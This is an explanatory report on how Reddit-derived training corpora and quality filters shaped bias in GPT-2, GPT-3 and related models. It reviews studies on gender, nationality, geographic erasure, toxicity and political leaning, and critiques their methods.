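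GPT-2's split between men and women within each job is mainly historical bias, because it matches the real American workforce, where most nurses, for example, are women. The match is also evidence against a strong effect from Reddit's mostly male users, at least on this question, because the pages they chose did not make jobs in GPT-2's text much more segregated by gender than they are in reality.

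The real labour market doesn't explain why GPT-2 clustered women into a few jobs, because it is much less concentrated. Vocabulary explains a little of the clustering. English has the feminine word "waitress" but no equivalent for "manager", so "waitress" is an especially likely completion for a woman. How often writers mention women's jobs may matter more. Kirk and colleagues cite an analysis of OntoNotes, another collection of news and web text, in which mentions of men were more than twice as likely as mentions of women to include a job title. If WebText had a similar gap, GPT-2 had fewer examples of women's jobs to learn from.

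GPT-2 gave 4% of Buddhist men the job of monk. Kirk and colleagues estimated that for this to be true in the United States, each of the country's roughly 1,000 Buddhist centres and monasteries would need more than 70 monks. Writers tend to call someone "a Buddhist man" when his religion matters to the story, so text that uses the phrase is unusually likely to be about a monk. First names do not draw attention to a group in this way, and they changed GPT-2's choice of jobs less. Journalists are also more likely to mention a plumber's sex if she is a woman, which may explain why GPT-2 gave women a larger share of male-dominated jobs than they really have.

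Kirk and colleagues did not check these explanations against WebText, but they repeated the test on XLNet, which was trained on books, Wikipedia, news and web pages collected without using Reddit's votes, and got consistent results. This makes English writing in general a more likely cause of the clustering than the tastes of Reddit's users.

### Nationalities and missing countries

*Nationality Bias in Text Generation* (Venkit, Gautam and colleagues, 2023) uses news articles as a benchmark for what GPT-2 writes about nationalities, since there are no statistics on how good or bad each nationality is. The researchers had GPT-2 write 100 stories about each of 193 nationalities, starting with prompts such as "The French people are", and another 100 starting with "The people are". They scored the stories from −1 to 1 using VADER, a program that looks up how positive or negative words are. They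 also scored 50 English-language articles from or about each country. The table gives some of the most positive and most negative results.

| Country | GPT-2's stories | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| France | 0.375 | 0.501 |
| Finland | 0.358 | 0.605 |
| United Kingdom | 0.287 | 0.102 |
| Sierra Leone | −0.702 | 0.232 |
| Tunisia | −0.722 | 0.063 |
| South Sudan | −0.728 | 0.169 |

"Good" and "important" were among the most frequent adjectives in the stories about France. For Tunisia they included "violent" and "terrorist".

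The news about Tunisia and South Sudan was slightly positive on average, so GPT-2's text did not simply reflect the tone of English-language journalism as a whole. But the articles included each country's own press, which American Reddit users probably seldom link to. If WebText covered South Sudan mainly through foreign reports of its civil war, one would expect a gap between GPT-2's text and the news. Reddit users' choice of pages could plausibly explain this gap, though a corpus of the most widely read English news sites might produce the same one. Venkit and colleagues inferred the link to WebText without examining how it describes these countries.

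Venkit and colleagues connect the pattern with internet use. Stories about the countries with the most internet users scored 0.495 on average, and stories about the countries with the fewest scored 0.176. This evidence is weaker than it looks. They grouped countries by total internet users rather than by the share of people online, so the groups partly reflect population. San Marino has about 34,000 inhabitants and therefore very few internet users, yet it was one of the five most positive nationalities. The average of 0.495 is also higher than France's 0.375, the highest score of any country, so the two figures can't come from the same calculation.

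Stories about richer countries were also more positive, with a correlation of 0.935, where 1 would be a perfect match. But the averages for the four income groups alone give that number, which suggests that the correlation was calculated from four points rather than 193 countries. With only four points, a strong correlation can easily occur by chance.

VADER's scores are also only a rough guide to prejudice. Sheng and colleagues found a correlation of 0.61 between its scores and people's ratings of regard. A story about a famine can be very negative without disrespecting the people who are starving.

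GPT-2 could also write positively about the same nationalities. When Venkit and colleagues put one favourable adjective, "hopeful" or "hard-working", before the nationality, South Sudan's score rose from its default of −0.728 to 0.170.

A model can also be biased against a country by rarely mentioning it. GPT-2 gave "I live in Canada" nine times the probability of "I live in Pakistan", although Pakistan has almost four times as many English speakers. That favours Canada by a factor of about 35 relative to the number of English speakers in each country. Schwöbel, Golebiowski and colleagues (2023), in *Geographical Erasure in Language Generation*, made this comparison for 127 countries and ten models, including all four sizes of GPT-2. They read the probabilities directly instead of collecting completions, and used 955 wordings of the prompt so that the result would not depend on any single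 wording.

They count a country as erased if its share of the world's English speakers is more than three times the probability that the model gives it. To measure how serious the problem is, they add up the following quantity for all the erased countries:

share of English speakers × ln(share of English speakers ÷ model's probability)

For example, if a country has 6% of English speakers but the model gives it a probability of 1%, it adds 0.06 × ln 6, or about 0.11. A country with 0.6% of speakers and a probability of 0.1% adds about 0.011. The model underestimates both by a factor of six, but the first error affects ten times as many people.

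Of the 127 countries, 105 had no such problem in any of the ten models. Eswatini, Madagascar, Nigeria, Pakistan and Uganda had it in all ten. Model size made little difference.

Schwöbel and colleagues then counted what was in a training corpus, which the other studies of people and places had not done. They used the Pile, which EleutherAI assembled from 22 collections, including OpenWebText2, and compared it with GPT-NeoX, a model EleutherAI trained on it.

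| Comparison | Erasure score |
|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX compared with the world's English speakers | 0.46 |
| The Pile's country mentions compared with the world's English speakers | 0.46 |
| GPT-NeoX compared with the Pile's country mentions | 0.08 |

GPT-2's output closely matched its corpus, which was already far from the population. Schwöbel and colleagues call this a correlation because they did not train a second model on a corpus with different counts. It is still much better evidence than comparing outputs with outside statistics alone.

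The study didn't make the same comparison for GPT-2 and WebText, so the link between them is an inference. Reddit's users are unlikely to be the main cause, however. Two of the ten models are open reproductions of Meta's LLaMA, and they erased the same five countries even though their training text did not come from Reddit's links. The common factor is the English-language web, where people in Pakistan and Nigeria write less, or other people write less about them, than their numbers would suggest.

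The choice of benchmark also matters. Under the test in *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP* (2026), for example, a model should give "I live in India" a probability of 10% if 10% of English speakers are Indian. But the figures for English speakers include people who use it as a second language. Someone in Lahore who speaks English at work may write to friends in Urdu, so even a complete archive of English writing would probably underrepresent Pakistanis by this benchmark.

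A developer can correct this kind of bias after pretraining. Schwöbel and colleagues trained the smallest GPT-2 further to bring its probabilities closer to the population figures. This greatly reduced the erasure, though less for verbs the extra training had not covered. The model became only slightly worse at predicting ordinary text.

### Toxic pages and toxic sentences

*RealToxicityPrompts* used Perspective API, a program for detecting abusive comments, to score the documents in GPT-2's training corpus, WebText, and in OpenWebText. Perspective estimates the probability that a text is toxic, which it defines as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion. The paper counted a document as toxic if it scored at least 0.5.

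By this measure, 4.3% of WebText was toxic, compared with 2.1% of OpenWebText. Each corpus has about 8 million documents, so roughly 340,000 were toxic in WebText and 170,000 in OpenWebText. WebText had the higher rate even though OpenAI had blocked offensive subreddits. The researchers suggest that both corpora reflect the natural rate of toxicity online, and cite an estimate of between 0.1% and 3%. WebText is above that range, but the estimate comes from a study of Twitter, and a long web page has more room for an insult than a tweet. The comparison with Twitter therefore can't show whether Reddit's users chose unusually toxic pages.

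Perspective also has a known bias toward overestimating the toxicity of African American English and of harmless sentences that mention a minority, such as "I'm a gay man". In the study's prompts, resemblance to African American English correlated weakly with higher toxicity scores (0.16). Some of the documents Perspective counted as toxic were probably harmless, and it may have missed hostility that avoids swearwords and slurs. It was still accurate enough to be useful, since the researchers agreed with it on 88 of the 100 OpenWebText documents they judged themselves. But a developer who used it to clean a corpus could remove a disproportionate amount of Black Americans' writing.

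The researchers also traced where the documents came from by looking up OpenWebText's web addresses in reliability ratings for news sites and in public archives of Reddit posts. Less reliable news sites tended to have a larger share of toxic pages, and they supplied at least 12% of the documents that OpenWebText shares with WebText. At least 212,000 OpenWebText documents, or 3%, had appeared on subreddits that Reddit had since banned or quarantined (kept online with restricted access). At least 63,000 of the documents shared with WebText had appeared on such subreddits, including 4,000 on r/WhiteRights. All these figures are minimums because the ratings and archives are incomplete.

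Pages shared by hostile communities were toxic more often than other pages. This is the audit's most direct evidence about Reddit's users, though people on other subreddits may have posted the same links. OpenAI could not have avoided all of these pages by relying on Reddit's own decisions to restrict communities, because Reddit did not quarantine r/The_Donald until June 2019, after OpenAI had announced GPT-2.

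The researchers tested the models on about 100,000 sentence openings from OpenWebText, generating 25 continuations of each. The percentages below are the share of openings for which a model produced at least one toxic continuation.

| Model | Training text | Non-toxic openings | Toxic openings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | Books | 60% | 90% |
| GPT-2 (smallest) | WebText | 48% | 88% |
| GPT-3 | Common Crawl, an expanded WebText, books and Wikipedia | 50% | 87% |
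| CTRL, set to write like Wikipedia | Many sources, including Wikipedia and OpenWebText | 44% | 82% |

GPT-2's 48% sounds high partly because the model had 25 chances to produce a toxic continuation. If every continuation of a non-toxic opening had the same probability of being toxic, a probability of 2.6% would produce that figure. GPT-1 did worst although its training data included no text from Reddit's links, so a model can evidently learn to write offensively without Reddit. A sample of the books GPT-1 was trained on also contained a lot of toxic language.

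The researchers also trained GPT-2 further on about 150,000 of the least toxic documents in OpenWebText, and the figure for non-toxic openings fell from 48% to 23%. When they used a similar number of the most toxic documents instead, it rose to 77%. The two versions started from the same model and differed only in the extra text, so this is direct evidence that a corpus affects how toxic a model's output is. But both sets of pages had reached 3 karma on Reddit, so the experiment doesn't show whether Reddit's users chose worse pages than other people would have.

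### After GPT-2

These rates do not apply to today's assistants. *Quite Good, but Not Enough* (2024), a study of nationality bias in ChatGPT, describes ChatGPT as a significant improvement on GPT-2, though, as its title indicates, problems remained. The improvement can't be credited to a better corpus alone, because ChatGPT also went through post-training and GPT-2 did not.

GPT-2 is still widely used. Hugging Face lists about 10 million downloads of the smallest version in a single month, compared with the 526,000 Kirk and colleagues reported for May 2021. The model's page there includes a warning that GPT-2's bias will also affect every version developers make by training it further.

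## Models trained on chosen online communities

Researchers can test whether a model picks up a community's views by training identical copies of it on text from different communities and comparing what the copies write. *RealToxicityPrompts* did much the same with toxic and non-toxic pages.

Ferrer, van Nuenen and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering and Categorising Language Biases in Reddit*, analysed which words tend to appear in similar contexts and found gender, religious and ethnic biases in several subreddits. They studied the communities' own language, so their results don't show how much of this bias a general language model would learn.

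### Left and right text from Reddit and the news

In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) continued pretraining GPT-2 and RoBERTa, a model that fills in missing words. They built six corpora of similar size. Three contained news articles from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets, and three contained posts from left-leaning, right-leaning and non-political subreddits. Each Reddit corpus had roughly 800,000 to 950,000 posts, averaging 35 to 50 tokens. They used a classifier to remove potentially hateful text, to avoid creating hateful models. They also kept to established media sources to find out whether text that is not openly hateful can still bias a model.

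The researchers measured the models' politics with the political compass test, a questionnaire of 62 statements such as "The rich are too highly taxed". The answers, which range from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", produce two scores between −10 and 10, one for economic left to right and the other for socially liberal to conservative. RoBERTa filled the gap in "I ___ with this statement", and the researchers compared the probabilities of words like "agree" and "oppose". GPT-2 wrote a reply to each statement, and another program classified whether the reply agreed. When people checked 110 replies from various models, they found a clear position in 80, and the program had classified 97% of those correctly.

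Left-leaning text generally moved the models to the left, and right-leaning text moved them to the right. The largest change was in RoBERTa's social score, which went from 2.97 to −3.03 after training on left-leaning Reddit posts. Most changes were much smaller.

| Text added to RoBERTa | Average change in social score | Average change in economic score |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit posts | 1.60 | 0.90 |
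| News articles | 0.64 | 0.61 |

In Feng and colleagues' results, Reddit posts changed models' social and economic scores more, on average, than news did. This fits their conclusion that Reddit has more influence on a model's social views, but not their conclusion that news has more influence on its economic views. Reddit may have had the larger effect because people who post about politics often state their opinions outright, while news articles mix opinions with reporting.

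The researchers also split each corpus at Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2017, and models trained on the later text usually ended up further from the political centre. Most of the years WebText covers are before that date. Training RoBERTa for longer on more partisan text did not push it to the extremes of the scale.

### Whether political content caused the changes

Further training on text unrelated to politics can change a model's score on the political compass. In *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test*, Kamal, Prakash and colleagues (2025) trained four small assistants further on four political and four neutral datasets. Each assistant had two scores, which gave 32 comparisons for each kind of text. Neutral text changed the score significantly in 26 comparisons, and political text in 24.

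*Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) describes models trained to like sports teams from either the American South or the coasts. The training changed the models' answers to many political questions, but not in a clear partisan direction.

A change in score is therefore weak evidence that a model has absorbed a community's politics, but the direction of the change is better evidence. In Feng and colleagues' experiment, left-leaning and right-leaning text generally moved the models in opposite directions, which a side effect of further training would not explain. Kamal and colleagues' result does not contradict this, because they compared political text with neutral text, not left-leaning text with right-leaning text.

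The smaller changes are still hard to interpret. Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, worked out how the test's website weights each answer. From their figures, purely random answers would give scores with a standard deviation of about 1.2 points on the social scale and 2.0 on the economic scale. RoBERTa's six-point move is far too large to dismiss as noise of that kind, but average economic changes of 0.61 and 0.90 are not. (This is only a rough yardstick, because RoBERTa's answers came from its probabilities rather than from random choices.)

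Debevc and colleagues also point out that a model that agrees with everything can end up near an edge of the compass. If training on Reddit arguments only made RoBERTa more likely to write "disagree", its score could change even if it treated particular issues the same way. The 2025 paper *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* defends the test on the grounds that other questionnaires show biases in the same direction. This helps answer doubts about the choice of questions, but another agree-or-disagree questionnaire could have the same problem.

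### Detecting hate speech and misinformation

Feng and colleagues also tested whether partisan text affected performance on practical tasks, which avoids relying on the compass. They trained the original RoBERTa and its four left- and right-leaning versions to detect hate speech and misinformation, using the same labelled examples for each model. The table shows how well the partisan versions detected hate speech against four groups, on a scale from 0 to 100.

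| Text added to RoBERTa | Black people | LGBTQ+ people | White people | Men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning news | 89.93 | 90.19 | 86.22 | 85.63 |
| Left-leaning Reddit | 89.84 | 89.96 | 85.13 | 86.20 |
| Right-leaning news | 88.81 | 88.91 | 86.35 | 86.93 |
| Right-leaning Reddit | 88.03 | 88.43 | 86.86 | 83.69 |

The left-leaning versions were better at detecting hatred of Black and LGBTQ+ people, and the right-leaning versions were slightly better at detecting hatred of White people. According to the paper, right-leaning versions also tend to do better for men, but the one trained on right-leaning Reddit did worst. The differences are mostly one or two points, and overall performance on hate speech hardly changed.

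Training had a larger overall effect on misinformation detection. The original RoBERTa scored 88.8, compared with 87.8 after training on left-leaning Reddit text and 86.0 after training on right-leaning Reddit text. The versions also made different mistakes. Both right-leaning versions failed to flag a false claim by Donald Trump that crime was reaching record levels, while both left-leaning versions failed to flag a false claim by Bernie Sanders about water prices in Flint, Michigan. The original model classified both claims correctly.

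Combining the partisan versions' judgements raised the misinformation score to 90.9, higher than any single version or the original. Combining several models often improves accuracy, so the gain may not be due entirely to political diversity.

### Tweets by Democrats and Republicans

In *CommunityLM*, Jiang, Beeferman and colleagues (2022) compared community-trained models with a survey of people. They classified Twitter users as Democrats if they followed at least six Democratic politicians and no Republican ones, and as Republicans if they followed at least two Republican politicians and no Democratic ones. They then trained one copy of the smallest GPT-2 on 4.76 million tweets from the Democrats and another on the same number from the Republicans.

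The American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey, had asked 3,080 adults in April 2020 to rate 30 people and groups from 0 to 100. For each person or group, the researchers gave both models a prompt such as "Joe Biden is the", generated 1,000 completions, and used a program to measure how positive they were. They then checked whether the model with the more positive completions corresponded to the party whose supporters gave the higher rating. The table shows the results for each method's best prompt or search.

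| Method | Correct |
|---|---|
| Answering "Democrats" every time | 70% |
| Original GPT-2, prompted to write as a Democrat or a Republican | 77% |
| GPT-2 design trained only on the tweets | 91% |
| GPT-3, prompted to write as a Democrat or a Republican | 93% |
| Searching the tweets for surnames and group names, and scoring them | 93% |
| GPT-2 trained further on the tweets | 97% |

The table's untrained rows show that GPT-2 did not reliably distinguish the parties without training on the tweets. The version trained only on tweets is especially useful evidence because the views in its output could not have come from other training text. But the best model beat a simple search by only about one item out of 30. Much of its output was also copied. With the best prompt, 65% of the Republican model's completions and 70% of the Democratic model's appeared in their training tweets.

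The test also ignores the size of any disagreement. The Democratic model's most likely noun for Anthony Fauci, the government's infectious disease expert, was "hero", with a probability of 10.4%. The Republican model's was "liar", at 3.0%, though "hero" had a probability of 2.1%. In the survey, the two parties' average ratings of Fauci differed by only about 8 points out of 100. A model can therefore rank the parties correctly while exaggerating how far apart they are.

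### Six communities and a model that was already biased

In *Exposing Bias in Online Communities through Large-Scale Language Models*, Wald and Pfahler (2023) also tested GPT-Neo before training it on any community. EleutherAI had trained GPT-Neo on the Pile, which includes OpenWebText2, so the model had already learned from pages that Reddit users chose.

Four of the six communities came from Reddit: r/WallStreetBets, which is about trading shares; a group of cryptocurrency subreddits; r/NoNewNormal, a since-banned subreddit that opposed COVID-19 restrictions; and posts from across Reddit that mentioned COVID-19. The others were ChristianChat, a Christian forum, and Ummah, a Muslim one. Each of the six supplied between 1.5 and 2.8 million pairs of posts and comments. The researchers then gave each model 266 prompts, such as "What do you think about women?", and generated 50 replies to each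 prompt.

They scored the replies with VADER, the word-based program that Venkit and colleagues used for nationalities. Here are some of the average scores for religious groups.

| Model | Christians | Jews | Muslims | Gap between Christians and Muslims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-Neo | 0.300 | 0.236 | 0.170 | 0.130 |
| ChristianChat | 0.316 | 0.225 | 0.080 | 0.236 |
| Ummah | 0.174 | 0.141 | 0.143 | 0.031 |
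| r/NoNewNormal | 0.119 | −0.028 | −0.018 | 0.137 |
| COVID-19 posts from all of Reddit | 0.012 | −0.015 | −0.013 | 0.025 |

The original model already favoured Christians over Muslims. Training on r/ChristianChat nearly doubled this gap, and training on r/Ummah almost removed it. Wald and Pfahler describe the r/NoNewNormal model as clearly favourable to Christianity, but its gap between Christians and Muslims is almost the same as the original model's, so that bias was there before training on the subreddit. The training did widen the gap between Christians and Jews, from 0.064 to 0.147.

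Of the six sets of posts, the one from all of Reddit is the closest to a mixed corpus, and training on it did not widen every gap. Wald and Pfahler say the resulting model had the largest gap between racial groups, 0.116 between its scores for Asian and Black people, but their figures for the original GPT-Neo give a larger gap of 0.162. Scores for almost every group fell, but people discussing a deadly disease naturally use negative words.

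Another problem is that VADER counts the word "poor" as negative and "rich" as positive, so a reply that repeats the prompt can seem prejudiced. This could have affected the original model's scores, which were 0.427 for rich people and 0.007 for poor people. Comparing models helps because VADER scored them all, but it doesn't fully solve the problem if some models repeat the prompt more often than others.

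### Subreddits as stand-ins for groups

In *OpinionGPT*, Haller, Aynetdinov and Akbik (2023) tried to build models that answer as members of particular groups. They used 13 "Ask a..." subreddits, such as r/AskAGerman and r/AskConservatives, where anyone can ask a question but only members of the group are supposed to answer. They selected up to 20,000 question-and-answer pairs from each, preferring the answers with the most upvotes. They then used these pairs to train 11 adapters for Meta's Llama 2. Adapters are small sets of extra parameters that change a model's behaviour.

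The answers often differed in the expected way. When asked about stricter gun laws, the conservative version gave an answer favoring more guns, while the liberal version gave one favoring a national register. But the prompt always named the subreddit, and Llama 2 may already have been able to imitate typical writing on r/AskConservatives before the new training. Haller and colleagues did not report any answers from the original model to the same prompts, so their examples don't show how much the new training contributed beyond the effect of the subreddit's name.

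The examples also show that a subreddit can fit its label poorly. The "women" version answered the question about guns as an Australian. The source for "old people", r/AskOldPeople, counts anyone born in or before 1980, including people in their forties. Haller and colleagues say their "Americans" are better understood as Americans who post on that particular subreddit.

The people who wrote the training answers differ from Americans in general because of how they were selected. They use Reddit, they enjoy answering strangers' questions, and other users upvoted what they wrote. The researchers then removed answers longer than 75 words, which probably excluded many opinions with caveats. Writers on r/AskAGerman also had to be comfortable in English. Non-Germans can vote there, so a popular answer may be one that foreign readers find entertaining or expect to hear.

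The same caution applies to *CommunityLM*, because someone who follows six politicians from one party and none from the other is probably more committed than most of that party's voters. *Geospatial AI, Dataverse Metadata, and the Study of Place-Based Government* (2026) suggests using community models to map partisan views by state or congressional district. Those maps would show the views of people who post, whose number and type could vary from place to place.

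### Averages and correlations in the World Values Survey

*Beyond Marginal Distributions* (Williams, Weeber and colleagues, 2026) tested a later OpinionGPT, built on Microsoft's small Phi-3 model, against the World Values Survey, a survey of people in many countries about politics, religion, family and trust. The study used 193 questions and ten groups, and left out teenagers because the survey covers only adults. Each version of the model answered every question 500 times.

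The researchers first compared the spread of answers to each question. For all ten groups, OpinionGPT's spread was closer to the real group's than the original Phi-3's was. In most cases it was also closer than the spread produced by persona prompting, which means asking the original model to answer as, for example, a person born and raised in Germany. This is good evidence that the subreddits contain some information about the groups they are named after. The match was worse for old people and people from the Middle East, possibly because Reddit represents them poorly.

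They then examined whether the model reproduced the relationships between answers to different questions. In a real population, groups that value religion highly may also value obedience highly. A model can get closer to the average answers and still miss this relationship, as the following invented example shows, with answers on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Group | Religion, survey | Obedience, survey | Religion, model | Obedience, model |
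|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.55 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.45 |

The model's average error is 0.12, compared with 0.20 for a model that always outputs 0.50. But in the survey, the more religious groups value obedience more (a correlation of 1), while in the model they value it less (a correlation of −1).

Williams and colleagues calculated the correlation between the ten groups' average answers for every pair of the 175 questions with ordered answers. They did this for both the survey and the model, then correlated the two resulting lists to measure how closely they matched. They also grouped the questions into 12 topics and repeated the comparison.

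| Compared with the full survey's correlations | Individual questions | Topics |
|---|---|---|
| OpinionGPT | 0.090 | −0.018 |
| Persona prompting | 0.158 | 0.240 |
| Survey answers with the groups shuffled | −0.004 | 0.001 |

The researchers split the survey's respondents in half, and the two halves matched at above 0.99, so noise in the survey does not explain the low scores. OpinionGPT recovered almost none of the pattern between questions and none of the pattern between topics. Persona prompting did somewhat better, but was worse at matching answers to individual questions. One possible reason is that each OpinionGPT group has a separately trained adapter, while the personas all share one model.

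The test's correlations describe differences among ten overlapping groups, so they don't show whether the same person who values religion also values obedience. Some groups also match the survey imperfectly. For instance, Williams and colleagues compared r/AskALiberal, whose name uses a mainly American label, with people in every country who placed themselves on the left. Phi-3 also tended to choose options near the end of a list. Reversing the options changed average answers by about a fifth of the scale, so the researchers used each order half the time.

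Training on survey answers may work better. *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* (2025) reports that a model trained this way reproduced disagreements between groups, including groups it had not been trained on. The study used OpinionQA, a collection of American survey questions, so its results are not directly comparable. But they suggest that the failure may come partly from the posts rather than from a general inability of language models to learn such patterns.

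### What applies to WebText

These experiments show that the choice of community can change a model's opinions, even without hateful text. Two of them used GPT-2 itself. Jiang and colleagues trained a model with GPT-2's design only on tweets, which is fairly close to how OpenAI trained the original, since each model learned everything from one corpus. WebText's selection very likely had at least some effect on GPT-2's views.

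But the experiments don't show how large that effect was or which direction it took. They mostly used text from one group at a time, whereas WebText combines pages that many groups chose. Suppose 90% of the text on a subject from one community supports a statement, and 10% from another does. Models trained on each community alone would differ by about 80 percentage points in how often they supported it. If a corpus drew 60% of its text on the subject from the first community and 40% from the second, 58% of that text would support the statement (0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 10%), only 8 points more than in an evenly mixed corpus.

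A model trained on a mix of text from two opposing communities would learn both ways of writing, and a cue in the prompt could bring out either. Further training on only one community does less to preserve the other side's views. That community's text also comes last in training, often in several passes, while OpenAI's corpus was mixed from the start. Both differences would tend to make a community's effect look larger in these experiments than in ordinary pretraining.

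WebText contains pages linked from Reddit rather than Reddit posts, so Feng and colleagues' news corpora are a better comparison than their Reddit ones. Training on news changed RoBERTa's scores by only about 0.6 points on average. Even that may overstate the effect, because the researchers deliberately separated left-leaning outlets from right-leaning ones. At least 40,000 WebText documents had also appeared on r/The_Donald, which is about 0.5% of the corpus if the true number is close to that minimum.

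A direct test would be to train two copies of GPT-2 from scratch on equal amounts of English web text, cleaned in the same way. One corpus would contain pages whose Reddit links had reached 3 karma, and the other pages selected without Reddit. A third copy, trained on pages whose links fell just short of 3 karma, would help separate the influence of the people who posted links from that of the people who voted on them. None of the community experiments made either comparison. Correlations between existing full-scale corpora and models can't replace these comparisons, because those models differ in other ways too.

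## Quality filters that learned from Reddit's votes

Reddit users' votes have also affected which pages enter corpora much larger than WebText. Developers used WebText and its reconstructions as examples of good text when they trained quality filters, which score web pages to select the ones that enter a corpus. A page that nobody posted on Reddit can pass such a filter if its wording resembles that of pages Reddit users upvoted.

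### GPT-3's filter

OpenAI wanted far more text for GPT-3 than Reddit's links could supply. Common Crawl offered nearly a trillion words, but Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) found in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* that unfiltered or lightly filtered versions of it tended to be lower in quality than curated datasets. They therefore trained a classifier, a program that sorts items into categories, to distinguish raw Common Crawl from reference text that included WebText, Wikipedia and a collection of books.

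The classifier used logistic regression on the words in each document. A word got a positive weight if it was more typical of the reference text and a negative weight if it was more typical of the raw crawl. The classifier added up the weights of a page's words and converted the total into a score between 0 and 1. The score did not take into account how many people liked the page, who wrote it or whether it was accurate.

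OpenAI didn't simply keep every page above a certain score. For each page, its software drew a random number from a Pareto distribution, in which most values are small and a few are large, and kept the page if the number was greater than 1 minus the score. OpenAI set alpha, the number that controls the shape of the distribution, to 9. In NumPy, the software library it used, a draw then exceeds any positive number *x* with probability (1 + *x*)<sup>−9</sup>. Replacing *x* with 1 minus the score gives:

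chance of keeping a page = (2 − score)<sup>−9</sup>

A page with a score of 1 always passes, while a page with a score of 0 has a 1 in 512 chance of passing. OpenAI let a few low-scoring pages through so that the corpus would include some text unlike the reference. It chose the value 9 to match the scores that the classifier gave to WebText. WebText therefore affected both how strict the filter was and which words raised a page's score.

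OpenAI filtered the crawl and removed near-duplicates, which shrank it from 45 terabytes to 570 gigabytes, about 1.3% of its original size. This filtered crawl made up 60% of the text GPT-3 saw in training. An enlarged version of WebText made up another 22%. It contained less than 4% of the available tokens, but OpenAI went through it almost three times and used less than half of the filtered crawl. More than four-fifths of GPT-3's training text therefore either came from Reddit's links or passed a filter that learned partly from them.

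### Testing the filter on school newspapers

OpenAI did not release its classifier, so Gururangan and colleagues built a copy to find out whose writing it would reject. They used 80 million words each from OpenWebText, Wikipedia and Books3, a large collection of e-books, as the reference text. They used 240 million words that Common Crawl had gathered in September 2019 as the raw crawl. The copy sorted about 92% of new documents correctly.

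They then needed writing from people whose circumstances they could estimate, and chose American high school newspapers, which are all the same kind of publication and come from schools with known addresses. The researchers collected articles from schools that used the same website template, and kept 910,000 from 1,410 schools, published between 2010 and 2019. They matched each school to official statistics on the school and its ZIP code or county.

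They ran a regression on 968 of these schools to estimate how a school's average score changes with one feature when the others stay the same. In the table, one point is 0.01 on the scale from 0 to 1.

| Difference between two otherwise similar schools | Difference in average score |
|---|---|
| County entirely rural rather than entirely urban | −6.9 points |
| All local adults have a college degree rather than none | +5.9 points |
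| Local homes worth twice as much | +1.0 point |
| Twice as many students | +0.6 points |
| Public rather than private | +1.5 points |

Each effect is modest, especially since few pairs of schools differ as much as the first two rows assume. But the effects add up, because wealth, education and urban location often go together. For example, one school might be in an entirely urban county and have 2,000 students, local homes worth $800,000 and a 60% share of graduates among local adults. Another might be in an entirely rural county and have 250 students, local homes worth $100,000 and a 15% share of graduates. By these estimates, the urban school's average score would be about 14 points higher.

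The features together explained only 14% of the variation between schools (R-squared of 0.14), so many rural schools must have scored higher than many urban ones. The regression also didn't control for what the students wrote about. If rural newspapers carry more announcements and fewer articles about national politics, part of the gap comes from subject matter rather than how rural students write. Schools in Democratic-leaning counties tended to score higher too, though this doesn't show whether filtering changes a corpus's political slant.

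### How the keep rule enlarges small differences

Gururangan and colleagues analysed the scores but did not apply OpenAI's rule for keeping pages. That rule turns a small difference in scores into a proportionally larger difference in the chance of being kept. Suppose a page from a city scores 0.37 and a page from the countryside scores 0.30, about the gap that the regression found between entirely urban and entirely rural counties. Their chances of passing are 1.2% and 0.8%, so the city page is nearly 50% more likely to enter the corpus. If the crawl contained equal numbers of such pages, 59% of those kept would be from cities. With a gap of 14 points, such as 0.40 against 0.26, the higher-scoring page would be more than twice as likely to pass.

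These chances apply to single pages, not to a school's average score, because the chance of passing rises steeply at high scores. If every article in a newspaper scored 0.30, about 0.8% would pass. If a third of the articles scored 0.90 and the rest scored 0, the average would still be 0.30, but about 14% would pass. A researcher would need the score of every article to work out how much of each school's writing would pass.

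An article's subject affected its score much more than the school's location did. In a separate analysis of 10,000 opinion pieces, Gururangan and colleagues found that articles about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than articles about food, and articles about sport scored 25 points higher. Doubling an article's length added 9 points, while using "I", "we" or "you" subtracted 5. Under OpenAI's rule, a 35-point rise from 0.30 to 0.65 makes a page eight times as likely to pass.

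Politics and sport are prominent in OpenWebText, so Reddit's votes could have contributed to this pattern. But the classifier also learned from Wikipedia and books in equal measure, and the researchers did not test each source separately. For example, encyclopaedia articles seldom contain "I" or "you", so Wikipedia alone might explain why personal writing scored lower. The experiment is good evidence about GPT-3's mixture of reference texts as a whole, but weaker evidence about the Reddit-derived part.

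### Scores and other standards of quality

A developer might accept these differences if the scores reflected accuracy or skill. To test for accuracy, Gururangan and colleagues scored 9,900 articles from news sources that fact-checkers consider reliable and 7,700 from sources they consider unreliable. The two sets of scores did not differ significantly. A false report can use the same vocabulary as a true one, so it would be hard to separate them with a classifier based only on wording.

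They also scored 12,100 essays from the Test of English as a Foreign Language. Essays with better marks from human examiners scored slightly higher, but the correlation was only 0.12, and the exam question mattered far more. An essay with a middling mark would typically score about 0.74 if the question was about advertisements, and 0.04 if it was about whether to travel in a group. Under OpenAI's rule, the first essay would have a 12% chance of passing and the second a 0.2% chance. The question about travel tended to prompt stories from personal experience.

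Among books that had won Pulitzer Prizes, the classifier rated poetry and plays much lower than non-fiction and novels. It rated them even lower than amateur fan fiction. The many books of prose in GPT-3's reference text probably explain this better than Reddit does.

None of these standards is neutral either, as the researchers acknowledge. They cite a 2016 study by the *Columbia Journalism Review*, which found that 84% of Pulitzer Prizes since 1918 had gone to White authors and 84% to men. But the tests do show that "high quality" in GPT-3's filter meant resemblance to a particular set of texts. (Gururangan and colleagues conclude that there is no truly general-purpose corpus.)

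### The Pile and PaLM

EleutherAI relied on Reddit's votes even more heavily when it filtered the web pages in the Pile. According to *The Pile* (2021), the paper that introduced the corpus, EleutherAI first tried using all of the Pile as the reference text, then chose only OpenWebText2. Every example of a good page that its classifier learned from had therefore earned enough karma on Reddit.

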